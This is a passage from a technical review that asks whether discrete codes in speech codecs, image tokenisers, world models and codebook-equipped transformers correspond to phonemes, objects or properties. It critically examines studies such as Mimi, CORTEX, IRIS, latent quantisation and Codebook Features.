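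The figure of six codes per phoneme also needs a better comparison. The researchers compared it with 82, the number each phoneme would get if 25 phonemes shared all 2,048 codes equally. But they found nearly 200 codes with an uncertainty below 2 bits, and because the average uncertainty was only 0.31 bits, few codes could have been above that level. So probably not many more than 200 codes occurred at all. If the phonemes shared those equally, each would get about eight, which is not far from six.

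The same phoneme also had different codes in the two sentences. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of codes have identical frequencies and 0.693 when they have no code in common. The divergence averaged 0.61 over 15 phonemes and reached 0.693 for /g/ and /s/. When the researchers divided the frames between the sentences at random, the average was 0.14.

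### Allophones or sentence effects?

Because the comparison uses only two sentences, a phoneme's codes in SA1 may all come from a single word. The only /g/ in SA1 begins "greasy", and the only /g/ in SA2 ends "rag", so the divergence for /g/ compares one word with another. It shows that the phoneme alone does not determine the code, but the difference could come from the neighbouring sounds, the position within the word or everything the speaker has said before.

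The researchers also report the uncertainty about the code for each of five phonemes. The next table shows these figures converted to effective numbers of codes and adds the words in which each phoneme occurs.

| Phoneme | Words in SA1 | Effective codes | Words in SA2 | Effective codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /k/ | dark | 2.4 | ask, carry, like | 10 |
| /l/ | all | 3.2 | oily, like | 15 |
| Vowel of "had" | had | 3.4 | ask, rag, that and others | 26 |
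| /t/ | suit, water | 4.3 | don't, to, that | 12 |
| /r/ | your, dark, greasy, year | 7.9 | carry, rag | 8.0 |

The phonemes that occur in only one word of SA1 have the fewest codes there, and four of the five phonemes have more codes in the sentence where they occur in more words. This supports the idea that codes depend on context. But /r/ has as many codes in two words as in four, so the number of words doesn't fully explain the number of codes. In SA1, /l/ occurs only in "all" and still has about three effective codes. The neighbouring phonemes in the transcript are the same for all 58 speakers, so these differences must come from voice, pronunciation or timing.

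Mimi's frames start at fixed intervals, regardless of when speech sounds begin and end. One frame might contain only the middle of an /s/, while another contains 45 milliseconds of /s/ followed by 35 of the next vowel. Both frames get the label /s/. If frames like the second have their own code, that code represents a transition between two sounds rather than an allophone of /s/.

Using only two sentences can also inflate purity. Neither sentence contains /p/, /b/, /f/ or /v/, so a code that covered both /k/ and /p/ would look like a pure /k/ code. A code for a transition, such as from /s/ to the vowel in "suit", would also look pure if that transition occurred only once in the sentence.

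In *Kanade*, Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) tested Mimi's first codebook on TIMIT without restricting the test to these two sentences, and measured a lower PNMI of 0.63. Differences in labelling could explain some of the drop from 0.84, but one would expect a lower score from adding phonemes and contexts anyway. For SpeechTokenizer, they measured 0.69, close to the 0.71 its developers reported.

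*Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) provides more direct evidence for allophones, using continuous speech features. It runs k-means with 32 clusters separately on each phoneme's activation vectors and compares the clusters with the types of sound before and after the phoneme. For the vowel of "cut", the clusters corresponded to different neighbouring sounds. Mimi's first codebook is trained to imitate a self-supervised speech model of this type, so its codes may divide phonemes in the same way.

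Repeating the Mimi analysis on many sentences could test whether the codes are mainly contextual variants of phonemes. The first step would be to measure the uncertainty about the code when only the phoneme is known. The second would be to add the neighbouring phonemes, the speaker or the frame's position within the phoneme, and see which reduces the uncertainty most. If the codes are mainly contextual variants, the neighbouring phonemes should reduce it most, including in sentences not used to fit the comparison.

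### Phonetic information in the other codebooks

Mimi's other seven codebooks had PNMI scores between 0.56 and 0.67, and the Mimi researchers infer that all eight carry phonetic information. However, they report shuffled scores only for the first codebook, and those for the others could be much higher. If the 2,436 frames of SA1 were spread evenly over 2,048 codes, codes assigned at random would have a PNMI of about 0.8. Actual usage was probably less even, which would lower that figure, but without the shuffled scores nobody can tell how much of the 0.56 to 0.67 reflects phonetic information rather than chance.

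Decoding gives better evidence that the later codebooks help to convey words. In the code-replacement test, making every code from the first codebook the same meant that it no longer distinguished any sounds. The word error rate was then 70 per cent, so about three words in ten were still correct. Replacing a single code made no difference, and the researchers suggest that the other codebooks compensated. That is possible, but one frame is only part of a word, and a test on eight sentences could easily miss a small effect.

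### Codes clustered from WavLM

Labrak and colleagues took WavLM's activation vectors every 20 milliseconds, grouped them with k-means, and aligned the resulting codes with phonemes in LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. This avoided both the long frames and the two fixed sentences. With 125 codes, many codes corresponded mainly to one phoneme, most clearly for silence, for consonants such as /s/, /f/ and /m/, and for several vowels. The pattern was similar when they fitted the clusters on each of four speech collections. With 250 codes, each phoneme had a more specific set of codes.

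Similar vowels often shared codes, as did similar consonants, so these codebooks merged phonemes as well as splitting them. The evidence is charts without a numerical score, so it does not show how often this happens. But the recordings contain many different sentences, so the codes' specialisation is probably not an effect of a few fixed words.

Huang and colleagues report numbers for WavLM clusters and several codecs. One codec is PAST, which *PAST* (2025) describes as trained with phonetic labels. Another is their own, Kanade, which learns to reconstruct both WavLM's activation vectors and the audio. For codecs with several codebooks, they tested the codebook with the most linguistic content, usually the first.

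| System | What shapes the codes | Codes | Codes per second | PNMI | ABX error across speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAST | Phonetic labels and audio | 1,024 | 50 | 0.87 | 4.2% |
| K-means | WavLM | 12,800 | 25 | 0.81 | 4.2% |
| SpeechTokenizer | HuBERT and audio | 1,024 | 50 | 0.69 | 4.5% |
| Mimi | WavLM and audio | 2,048 | 12.5 | 0.63 | 7.8% |
| Kanade | WavLM and audio | 12,800 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 24.3% |
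| WavTokenizer | Audio | 4,096 | 40 | 0.17 | 31.5% |

Larger codebooks tend to have higher PNMI, which probably raises the k-means codes' scores. But size can't explain the main pattern, since WavTokenizer has four times as many codes as PAST and a far lower score. Training on phonetic labels or on a self-supervised speech network makes a bigger difference. Still, Huang and colleagues found that Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and most of the other systems each have a substantial group of codes with no clear relation to phonemes, which an average PNMI does not reveal.

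Codes can also carry pitch. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict a speaker's pitch from a sequence of codes. Its predictions correlated with the actual pitch at 0.46 for Mimi's first codebook and 0.75 for Kanade at 25 codes a second. Some of this correlation could come from the words, since a model that identifies a stressed syllable can predict that the pitch will rise. Any pitch information that the codes carry directly would be another reason why one phoneme has several codes.

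### What "semantic" means

Developers often call a codebook like Mimi's first one "semantic" and the others "acoustic". *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025), for example, calls each code from Mimi's first codebook "the semantic token". Speech engineers usually don't use "semantic" in the linguistic sense of relating to meaning, which would suggest that the codes for "big" and "large" should be similar.

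The distinction between semantic and acoustic codes became common with *AudioLM* (2022), which combines semantic codes from a self-supervised speech network with acoustic codes from an audio codec. The semantic codes were much better at separating pairs such as "bit" and "bet", while the acoustic codes gave better sound. *Moshi* explains that language models need semantic codes as well as acoustic ones because they do not produce intelligible speech without either semantic codes or a text to follow. The survey *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) keeps the name "semantic" by convention, but defines semantic tokens as those whose main purpose is not reconstruction. It notes that some researchers consider "phonetic" more accurate, and *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) uses "phonetic tokens" instead.

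In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vectors behind the codes reflect meaning or sound. They cut individual words out of LibriSpeech and paired them in two ways. Synonyms, such as "big" and "large", came from the dictionary database WordNet. Near-homophones were pairs in which few changes turn one phoneme sequence into the other, with a limit of 0.4 on the normalised distance. "Accept" and "except", for example, differ in one phoneme out of six, a distance of about 0.17. If the vectors reflected meaning more than sound, the synonyms should have been closer together than the near-homophones.

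In all four codecs, including Mimi, near-homophones were closer to each other than synonyms were. In EnCodec and another codec trained only on reconstruction, synonyms were often no closer than random pairs once the researchers had added together the vectors from the first few codebooks. A second experiment used MRI films of people speaking, which show how wide the airway is at 120 places between the lips and the larynx. These widths correlated with Mimi's vectors, and comparing the codebooks indicated that imitating WavLM had added phonetic information to the first codebook. The other seven together also contained a substantial amount. This supports the Mimi study's claim, which was uncertain because the study lacked baselines.

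Shi and colleagues also compared the codecs with the text representations of the language models that use them. On a scale where 1 means the same arrangement of words, Mimi scored 0.329. Randomly pairing words with recordings lowered the score by 0.087, so most of the similarity did not depend on matching each word with its own recording.

These results suggest that sound influences the vectors far more than meaning does, but they do not rule out that the codes contain some information about meaning. The researchers measured distances between isolated words, and a trained classifier might find information that has little effect on distance. Isolating the words also removes the context that often determines their meaning.

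There is little reason to expect individual codes to represent meaning. A word that lasts 400 milliseconds covers five of Mimi's codes, and the sound of each fifth has almost no connection with the word's meaning. The letters of "big" have no meaning either, but a language model can learn what the word means from the sentences in which it occurs. In the same way, a speech model can learn meanings from sequences of codes that only represent sounds, but it needs the same word to produce similar sequences in different voices.

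### The closest linguistic unit

Recognising words does not require a close match between single codes and phonemes. Kanade's PNMI is only 0.58, and 0.49 in its faster version, but speech recognisers trained on its codes made fewer errors than those trained on any other codec Huang and colleagues tested. They suggest that the codes may include other linguistic information that helps identify words, though they have not confirmed this. *LM-SPT* (2025) similarly argues that a high PNMI mainly reflects local consistency with phonemes, not the content of a whole utterance.

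Codes from codebooks based on WavLM or HuBERT are closest to a linguistic unit smaller than a phoneme. Each code usually represents a short piece of sound typical of some pronunciations of one phoneme or a few similar ones, and several codes together cover roughly one phoneme. Researchers have not yet shown that the divisions within a phoneme follow its allophones, because voice, pitch and the placement of frames could also produce them. Codes from codecs trained only on reconstruction match phonemes much less well and do not clearly approximate any linguistic unit.

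## Do image and world-model codes correspond to objects?

Nobody has a list of visual units comparable to the phonemes of speech. In a photograph of a goldfinch, a code could correspond to the bird, its beak, a patch of yellow or a blurred twig, or to something without a name, such as the lower edge of a light shape against a dark background. Researchers have looked for objects mainly in the codes of image generators and world models.

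### From pixels to a grid of codes

An image encoder usually consists of convolutional layers. Each layer computes the vector at every position from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 × 3 positions. Some layers halve the width and height. Four halvings turn 256 × 256 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid. After quantisation, reading the grid row by row gives a sequence of 256 indices.

The windows determine how far beyond its own patch of 16 × 16 pixels a code can depend on the image. At full resolution, a 3 × 3 window extends one pixel further on every side. After four halvings, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so the same window extends 16 pixels further. With two such layers at each of the five resolutions, a code depends on 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 62 pixels beyond its patch on every side, which makes a square 140 pixels wide. A code can depend on the whole picture if the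 encoder is deeper or has an attention layer, which combines information from all positions. The code at a dog's ear may therefore reflect the lawn behind the dog. The decoder's layers also mix positions, so replacing one code can alter pixels outside its patch.

*Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) compares the codes of five image tokenisers with words, using codebooks of 1,024 to 16,384 codes and photographs with captions in many languages. Nearly every code in a codebook had appeared by the hundredth photograph. A hundred photographs don't show thousands of kinds of object, so most codes in the larger codebooks cannot be names for particular kinds. From a separate correlation analysis, the researchers conclude that codes typically represent parts of objects and are worse at representing whole objects or fine details. This conclusion describes codebooks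 in general and doesn't identify which part, if any, a given code represents.

### Finding the codes behind a concept

In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues start from a concept and search for its codes. Counting the most common codes in pictures of dogs would also pick up codes for grass and sky, so their method, CORTEX, uses a classifier, called an "information extractor", that predicts the concept from the grid of code vectors. To train it, they generated a million pictures with a VQGAN that has 16,384 codes, a thousand pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their best extractor identified the right category for 53 per cent of pictures and had it among its top five guesses for 78 per cent.

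The "sample-level" method examines individual pictures. It makes several copies of a picture's code vectors with a little noise added, computes how the concept's probability would change with each number in the vectors, and averages these gradients over the copies. A position's importance is the largest absolute value in its averaged gradient. For each concept, the researchers took the 20 most important codes in every training picture and kept the 100 that recurred most often. The codes they illustrate recur on parts of things, one on the red crowns of black grouse and another on candle flames.

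To test these lists, they masked patches in new pictures where the listed codes occurred, then ran four existing classifiers on the masked pictures. For comparison, they masked the patches of the 100 most common codes for the concept. The table gives the results for one of their three extractors.

| Classifier | Accuracy on intact pictures | CORTEX codes masked (about 41 patches) | Most common codes masked (about 64 patches) |
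|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 22.0% | 24.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 49.4% | 51.7% |

Masking CORTEX's codes lowered accuracy more even though it covered about a third fewer patches, so the method finds informative places. But ViT-B/16 kept five sixths of its accuracy with the same patches missing, so the rest of the image usually contained enough to recognise the object. Much of the other classifiers' loss may come from coping poorly with missing patches. Masking also blanks out pixels in a finished image, so it tests a code's location rather than how the decoder uses the code.

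Codes and concepts don't match one to one. Each of the thousand concepts has a list of 100 codes, which makes 100,000 entries drawn from 16,384 codes, so the average code is on about six lists. This sharing would be expected if codes represent parts, since many birds have similar beaks.

CORTEX's "codebook-level" method searches the whole codebook without starting from the codes of real pictures. It gives every grid position a probability for each of the 16,384 codes, selects codes with Gumbel-softmax, and adjusts the probabilities until the extractor detects the concept with high confidence. A mask can confine the search to one region. Yang and colleagues tested this on 500 generated pictures of ten kinds of bird, arranged in pairs such as goldfinch and water ouzel. In each picture, they replaced the codes in a 4 × 4 region, or 16 of the 256 positions, to make the bird look like the other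 kind in its pair. They then decoded the grid and ran the four classifiers on the new picture.

For ResNet18, the average probability of the original species fell from 0.795 to 0.505, and that of the target species rose from 0.016 to 0.178. Optimising continuous vectors and then rounding them to the nearest codes had a smaller effect, with final probabilities of 0.571 and 0.143. Changing the codes provides better evidence than masking because the decoder generates a new image from them. The search also did not use the four classifiers, so the new codes probably did more than exploit a weakness of the extractor.

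Still, the original bird remained more probable on average than the target. The experiment also lacked a control with random codes in the same region, which would have shown how much of the original bird's lost probability was due simply to damage. The search finds an arrangement of 16 codes at particular positions and doesn't assign a meaning to any single code.

### Demographic bias in an image generator

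Yang and colleagues also used the sample-level method to study bias in DALL-E mini, a small text-to-image generator. They generated 10,000 pictures from the prompt "A white doctor in the hospital" and 10,000 from "A black doctor in the hospital", and trained an extractor that distinguished the two sets with 99.95 per cent accuracy. For each set, they listed the ten most frequent of the important codes. They then generated 2,000 pictures from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital". Codes from the white-doctor list occurred 8.55 times per picture and codes from the black-doctor list 2.32 times. In a similar comparison of men and women, the figures were 8.27 and 3.43.

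The size of the gap depends on how many codes each training picture contributes. The ratio between the white and black lists is 3.7 with the 20 most important codes from each picture, but 2.0 with only five. The codes may also reflect more than skin colour, because the extractor can use any difference between the two sets of pictures, including lighting or background. Running the extractor on the 2,000 neutral pictures and counting its answers would have measured the bias more directly. The researchers report that the neutral prompt consistently produced white men, so the code counts agree with what a viewer would see. The advantage of the code counts is that they show which codes and places in the picture someone could try to edit.

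### The codes of a game-playing agent

In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested the world model of IRIS, a reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. IRIS encodes each game screen with a codebook of 512 codes and trains a transformer to predict how the codes will change after each action. The researchers trained it on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and then recorded 127,434 steps of play over 714 episodes.

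The researchers used Grad-CAM, which estimates each region's influence from a network's activations and gradients. They applied it at the decoder's input, one code at a time, masking out the values of the other codes. This gave a heatmap over the game screen for every code the model selected. They dropped the 90 per cent of heatmaps that contained only zeros. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes.

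The researchers then cropped the screen to the highlighted regions and checked whether crops for the same code looked alike. They fed each crop to ResNet50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and took the activation vector of its last hidden layer. They measured a code's consistency as the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and the mean of those vectors. For most codes, consistency was hardly higher than for crops drawn at random.

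A few codes were more consistent. The crops for code 46 showed the numbers in the player's inventory, and those for codes 0, 360 and 192 mostly showed stone, grass and water, though some of the "water" crops showed other things. The researchers found only a handful of codes that came close to this consistency. They also examined pairs of codes that often occurred together, in case a pair represented something that neither code did alone. The crops for the two most frequent pairs were very consistent, but each pair appeared in only about 0.1 per cent of observations. All of one pair's appearances came from a single episode, in which successive screens look much alike anyway.

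Eaton and colleagues conclude that vector quantisation alone does not make a model interpretable. One reason they suggest is that training only requires the codes to jointly reconstruct the whole screen, so nothing makes the network put one object in one code. Another is that the encoder is deep enough for every code to depend on the entire screen.

Their method is too indirect to show that most of the codes lack a consistent meaning. If 205,231 heatmaps are a tenth of the total, there were about two million, or 16 per screen, so the analysis used fewer than two codes per screen on average. An empty heatmap doesn't show that a code is meaningless, because standard Grad-CAM sets negative scores to zero and can therefore hide a code's effect on the picture. If the codes with empty heatmaps differ from the rest, the results could be biased in either direction.

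The similarity measure may also miss real consistency. ResNet50 was trained on photographs, so its features may be similar for all small crops of blocky game graphics, or may differ for reasons unrelated to what the crops show. Testing the measure on crops known to show the same thing, such as grass, would have shown how high the score can go. Better still, the researchers could have used the game's own record of what is in each square, which it needs for drawing, to count how often each code occurs with each object, as speech researchers do with codes and phonemes.

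The coarse grid may also explain the result. About 16 codes cover a screen full of terrain, creatures and inventory numbers, so most codes have to describe several things at once. A finer grid might have produced codes that match objects better, or codes that match only pieces of them. One agent with inconsistent codes is enough to show that quantisation doesn't guarantee interpretable codes, so the study supports its main conclusion in that limited sense. It can't show how common the problem is in other world models.

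### World models and visual codes since 2025

*Probing the Latent World* adds a codebook of eight codes to V-JEPA 2, a video world model that learns by predicting the activation vectors of hidden parts of a video, and leaves the network unchanged. The study compares pairs of action categories that differ mainly in the angle of a grasp, the shape of an object or the timing of a movement. The frequencies of the codes differed significantly in all three comparisons, but knowing a code gave only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category.

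The paper divides these figures by 3 bits, the most that one of eight codes can carry, and reports 1.2 to 3.9 per cent. But a choice between two equally common categories contains only 1 bit, so the codes removed roughly 4 to 12 per cent of the uncertainty about the category. This is still small, and no code came close to representing an action. The paper presents the overlap as evidence that the network has learned physical structure common to many actions. But only five of the eight codes were used, which is too few to separate many kinds of movement whatever the network has learned. A larger codebook on the same activation vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

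Developers of world models often judge codes by how well the agent performs. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) compares several ways to present the same codes to the rest of the model. In its example, code A has coordinates (0.5, −0.5) and code B has coordinates (0, 0.5), so A is higher on the first scale and lower on the second. The agent learned faster when its other networks received these coordinates than when they received only the code's index or a separate on-off input for each code. The order along each scale was therefore useful for control, but the comparison doesn't show whether a scale corresponds to anything a person would name, such as speed.

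In *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a language model can learn about a still picture from its codes. They quantised the activation vectors of a vision network with either one codebook of 16,384 codes or eight such codebooks in sequence. They then trained the language model to answer questions from the code indices alone, on eight benchmarks that include reading charts and printed documents. They also tried giving it only four of the eight codes.

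| Codes per patch | Bits per patch | Reconstruction error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single codebook | 14 | 0.027 | 51.2 |
| From codebooks 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the sequence | 56 | 0.028 | 59.3 |
| From codebooks 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the sequence | 56 | 0.246 | 60.7 |
| From all eight codebooks | 112 | 0.016 | 64.0 |

The third row has nine times the reconstruction error of the first but a much higher score. Zou and colleagues conclude that reconstruction error is an unreliable guide to how much of a picture's content the codes preserve. The error in that row is high largely because the first codebook's rough description is missing, but the language model never has to reconstruct the vector. More surprisingly, the half of the codes that came from later codebooks, which only correct earlier ones, was as useful as the half that included the first codebook. In this system, information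 about what a patch shows is spread over several codes, so a search for a single code that means "door" or "letter e" would probably fail.

### Why reconstruction does not single out human categories

Factors of variation are the properties in which pictures differ, such as colour, shape and position. A representation is disentangled if each of its parts corresponds to one factor, so that changing the colour of an object changes only the part for colour. Suppose pictures show a red or blue circle or square, all four equally often, and a network describes each picture with one code from each of two codebooks. It could do so in either of these ways:

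| Picture | Scheme 1: colour code | Scheme 1: shape code | Scheme 2: code X | Scheme 2: code Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A decoder can reconstruct every picture perfectly from either scheme. Both schemes use every code equally often and take 2 bits, and in both, knowing one code gives no information about the other. Yet in scheme 2, code Y is 1 for red circles and blue squares and 2 for the rest, a grouping that has no ordinary name. Neither reconstruction loss nor code usage therefore distinguishes the scheme people would choose from the other.

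Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general result of this kind for continuous factors. If two or more independent factors generate the data, there are infinitely many ways to transform them so that every new variable depends on every old one but the new variables have the same distribution. For example, if colour a and size b are independent and both follow the standard bell curve, so do (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A decoder that first undoes this mixing produces the same pictures as before, so the pictures alone don't determine which pair of variables generated them.

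The theorem allows a network to find the human factors, but only if the model has built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested how well existing assumptions worked by training more than 12,000 models, covering six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. All these models were continuous VAEs, so the experiment doesn't measure how codebooks behave, but the two schemes in the table show that making the representation discrete doesn't remove the ambiguity.

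### A small codebook for each dimension

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, build in the assumption that pictures arise from combinations of a few separate properties. Their encoder outputs a short list of numbers, twice as many as the dataset has factors, and rounds each one to the nearest of ten learned values in its own codebook. The codes therefore form a grid, as in finite scalar quantisation, but training can shift the grid lines. Because each value appears in many combinations, training favours a decoder that treats it the same way in all of them. The researchers also apply strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler networks.

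The grid rules out the mixing of colour and size in the previous example, because the mixed variables would generally need more than ten values each. Scheme 2 in the table also has two values per codebook, so the grid allows it and the penalty has to rule it out. A decoder for scheme 2 must combine X and Y to find the shape, which is more complicated than reading it from one code. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from such a grid to the data will be the true one, or close to it.

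Their main score, modularity, measures whether each dimension carries information about only one factor. For each dimension, they calculate the share of each factor's uncertainty that it removes, then divide the largest share by the sum of the shares. With two factors, a dimension that removes 60 per cent of the uncertainty about colour and 20 per cent about size gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. They then rescale the result so that complete mixing scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1, which turns 0.75 into 0.5. A model's score is the average over its dimensions.

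| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE (a continuous method) | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Latent quantisation | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Latent quantisation had the highest average by a wide margin. Changing one value at a time in the Isaac3D model and decoding the result usually changed one property of the scene, such as the lighting or the robot arm's position, and sometimes two. Removing the weight decay lowered the average from 0.76 to 0.63, so the grid accounts for only part of the gain. Adding weight decay to the VQ-VAE brought its scores close to those of latent quantisation, and on Falcor3D it scored 0.74, higher than the 0.71 in the table.

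It is less clear whether every dimension needs its own codebook. Hsu and colleagues found that sharing one codebook among all dimensions lowered the average to 0.68. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) instead favours a shared codebook, but its evidence comes partly from comparing two models that also differ in whether the encoder samples its codes at random. In both papers, single numbers work better than vectors as codes. In the later study, switching to vectors noticeably reduced disentanglement on Shapes3D.

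Hsu and colleagues also state that they don't understand why their method works so well, and they worry that it suits the benchmarks too closely. In these datasets, as in their model, the factors take discrete values and there is almost no noise. Latent quantisation got its lowest score on MPI3D, which comes from a real robotic apparatus. On that dataset, a simple linear model also read the factors less well from the codes (0.63) than from the plain autoencoder's output (0.72).

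### Separate codes for objects and their properties

Latent quantisation describes a scene with one list of properties, which works poorly when the scene contains several objects. Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024), in *Neural Language of Thought Models*, first divide the scene into objects and then quantise the properties of each. Their method, semantic vector quantisation, works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors.
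2. A fixed number of "slots", vectors that start with random values, divide up the grid. Each grid position distributes its attention among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others.
3. Each slot becomes a weighted average of the features assigned to it, adjusted by a small network. After several rounds of this, a slot usually covers one object or the background.
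4. The method cuts every slot into equal blocks, typically eight, and replaces each block with the nearest code from that block's own codebook at the end of every round. All slots use the same set of codebooks.
5. A transformer reconstructs the picture from the codes.

Splitting the slots into blocks reduces the number of codes needed, as product quantisation does. If an object can have one of 7 colours and 12 shapes, a codebook for whole objects needs 7 × 12 = 84 entries, while separate codebooks for colour and shape need 7 + 12 = 19. When the researchers quantised whole slots, the model failed to separate the objects in simple scenes. The loss doesn't specify which block should encode colour, but the blocks specialise during training, probably because a codebook used for every object works best if it encodes a property that all objects have.

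Wu and colleagues replaced codes one at a time in a scene of simple solids and decoded the result. Replacing the code in block 7 changed an object's colour but not its shape, size or position, and did not affect the other objects. Block 1 controlled horizontal position, and block 3 controlled both position and size. There were exceptions, including a cylinder that disappeared. The researchers also processed 1,000 pictures and collected the objects assigned any of three codes in block 7. These objects were grey, purple and teal, the same colours the codes had produced when swapped in. Because both tests linked the codes to the same colours, this is the closest match between codes and human categories among these image studies. However, the evidence comes from one scene and a few codes, without a purity score for the whole codebook.

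In another experiment, a small transformer received the codes for four objects and had to identify the one with a property that none of the others shared. It was trained on some colours and shapes and tested on different ones. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Input | Accuracy on new colours and shapes |
|---|---|
| VQ-VAE, code indices | 24.0% |
| VQ-VAE, code vectors | 55.6% |
| Continuous slots and blocks (SysBinder) | 67.6% |
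| Semantic vector quantisation, code indices | 46.8% |
| Semantic vector quantisation, code vectors | 99.1% |

The codes contained the information the task required, but it was not accessible from the indices alone. Wu and colleagues explain that two codes may stand for the same colour. The codes' vectors can reveal this, but their index numbers cannot. Even in a model designed to give properties their own codes, one property may have several codes, as phonemes do in speech codebooks. One code can also cover several colours. Some of the test scenes have 137 possible colours, but each codebook had only 64 codes, so a single codebook could not have distinguished them all.

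### From synthetic scenes to photographs

Both designs have succeeded most clearly on images that a program generated from a short list of properties. That list provides the labels for scoring and also makes the designers' assumptions true. Wu and colleagues say they have shown their method to work well only on synthetic data. They also point out that all its codes are discrete, while position and pose vary continuously. The model separates objects less accurately in more complicated scenes. On a scale where 100 means the slots match the objects' true outlines, it scored about 91 on plain solids and 71 when the objects and background had detailed textures.

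Their most realistic test used scenes rendered from 3D scans of real shoes, bottles, cans and cups. A small model drew smoothed-out objects. A larger one, with 256 codes per codebook, improved the FID from 114 to 73. The researchers present this as some evidence that the method can scale, but they didn't report whether the codes still corresponded to separate properties of the objects.

Photographs of streets or kitchens are harder because they can contain far more objects than the four to eight slots in these experiments, the objects overlap and have parts of their own, and there is no complete list of factors to score against. Researchers could use photographs in which people have outlined objects and parts, count how often each code falls within each outline, and swap the codes that match best. Until the structured designs are tested this way, their results on rendered solids are weak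 evidence of whether the same codes would correspond to objects in photographs. The codebooks that generators like VQGAN use for photographs have no slots or separate property codes, and the limited evidence suggests that any correspondence is with parts of objects and involves combinations of codes.

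## Can a language model run on discrete codes, and can the codes steer it?

Speech and image systems usually have codebooks at one point in the network, between an encoder and a decoder. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (*Codebook Features*, 2023) instead put codebooks in every layer of a language model. They tested whether the model still worked, what its codes responded to, and whether switching on a code changed the model's output.

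### Codebooks inside a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, not codes. Tokens here are words, parts of words or single digits. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector using attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which processes each position separately.

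Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook on the output of each attention head, each MLP block, or both, just before that output enters the residual stream. The quantiser compares the activation vector with every code by cosine similarity, selects the k most similar codes, and outputs the sum of their vectors.

| Code | Vector | Cosine similarity to (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.94 |
| B | (1, 1) | 0.91 |
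| C | (0, 1) | 0.35 |
| D | (−1, 0) | −0.94 |

The quantiser selects A and B and outputs their sum, (2, 1). This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a, higher than that of either code alone, but it is 2.6 times as long as a. An activation of (1.6, 0.6) would give the same output, because cosine similarity ignores length. A code is therefore either on or off, and it contributes the same vector whenever it is on. As *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) points out, these codebooks are part of the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a separate model.

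The training loss has two terms with equal weight. One is the language model's original loss, the average of −log p for the correct next token. The other is the mean squared error between the codebook's input and its output, which in the example would shorten A and B until their sum was close to (0.8, 0.3). A code vector's length doesn't affect whether the quantiser selects it, so without the second term the vectors can keep growing and make training unstable. This term updates only the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found it important to stop its gradient from reaching the input, where it would have damaged the network's capabilities, so their loss has no counterpart to the VQ-VAE's commitment term.

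One approach adds codebooks to a trained language model and fine-tunes the whole network with the straight-through estimator. This takes less compute than training from scratch, but it changes the network that the researchers set out to interpret.

### The capacity of a codebook

The order of the k selected codes doesn't matter, so a codebook of C codes has C! / (k!(C − k)!) possible selections. The base-2 logarithm of this number, rounded up, is the maximum number of bits the codebook can pass on per token.

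| What passes through | Bits |
|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 100 codes out of 10,000 | 804 |
| 8 codes out of 10,000 | 91 |
| 1 code out of 10,000 | 14 |

Tamkin, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) write in a summary for the research institute FAR.AI that the models usually lose less than 5 per cent of their accuracy even when the information shrinks by a factor of more than 100. Replacing 1,024 numbers with eight codes does reduce the capacity by a factor of 180, but using 100 codes reduces it by a factor of only 20. The factor is also smaller for the attention codebooks in the paper's largest model, where the 1,024 numbers are divided among 16 heads. Each head outputs 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits, which its codebook reduces to 91 bits, a factor of about 11.

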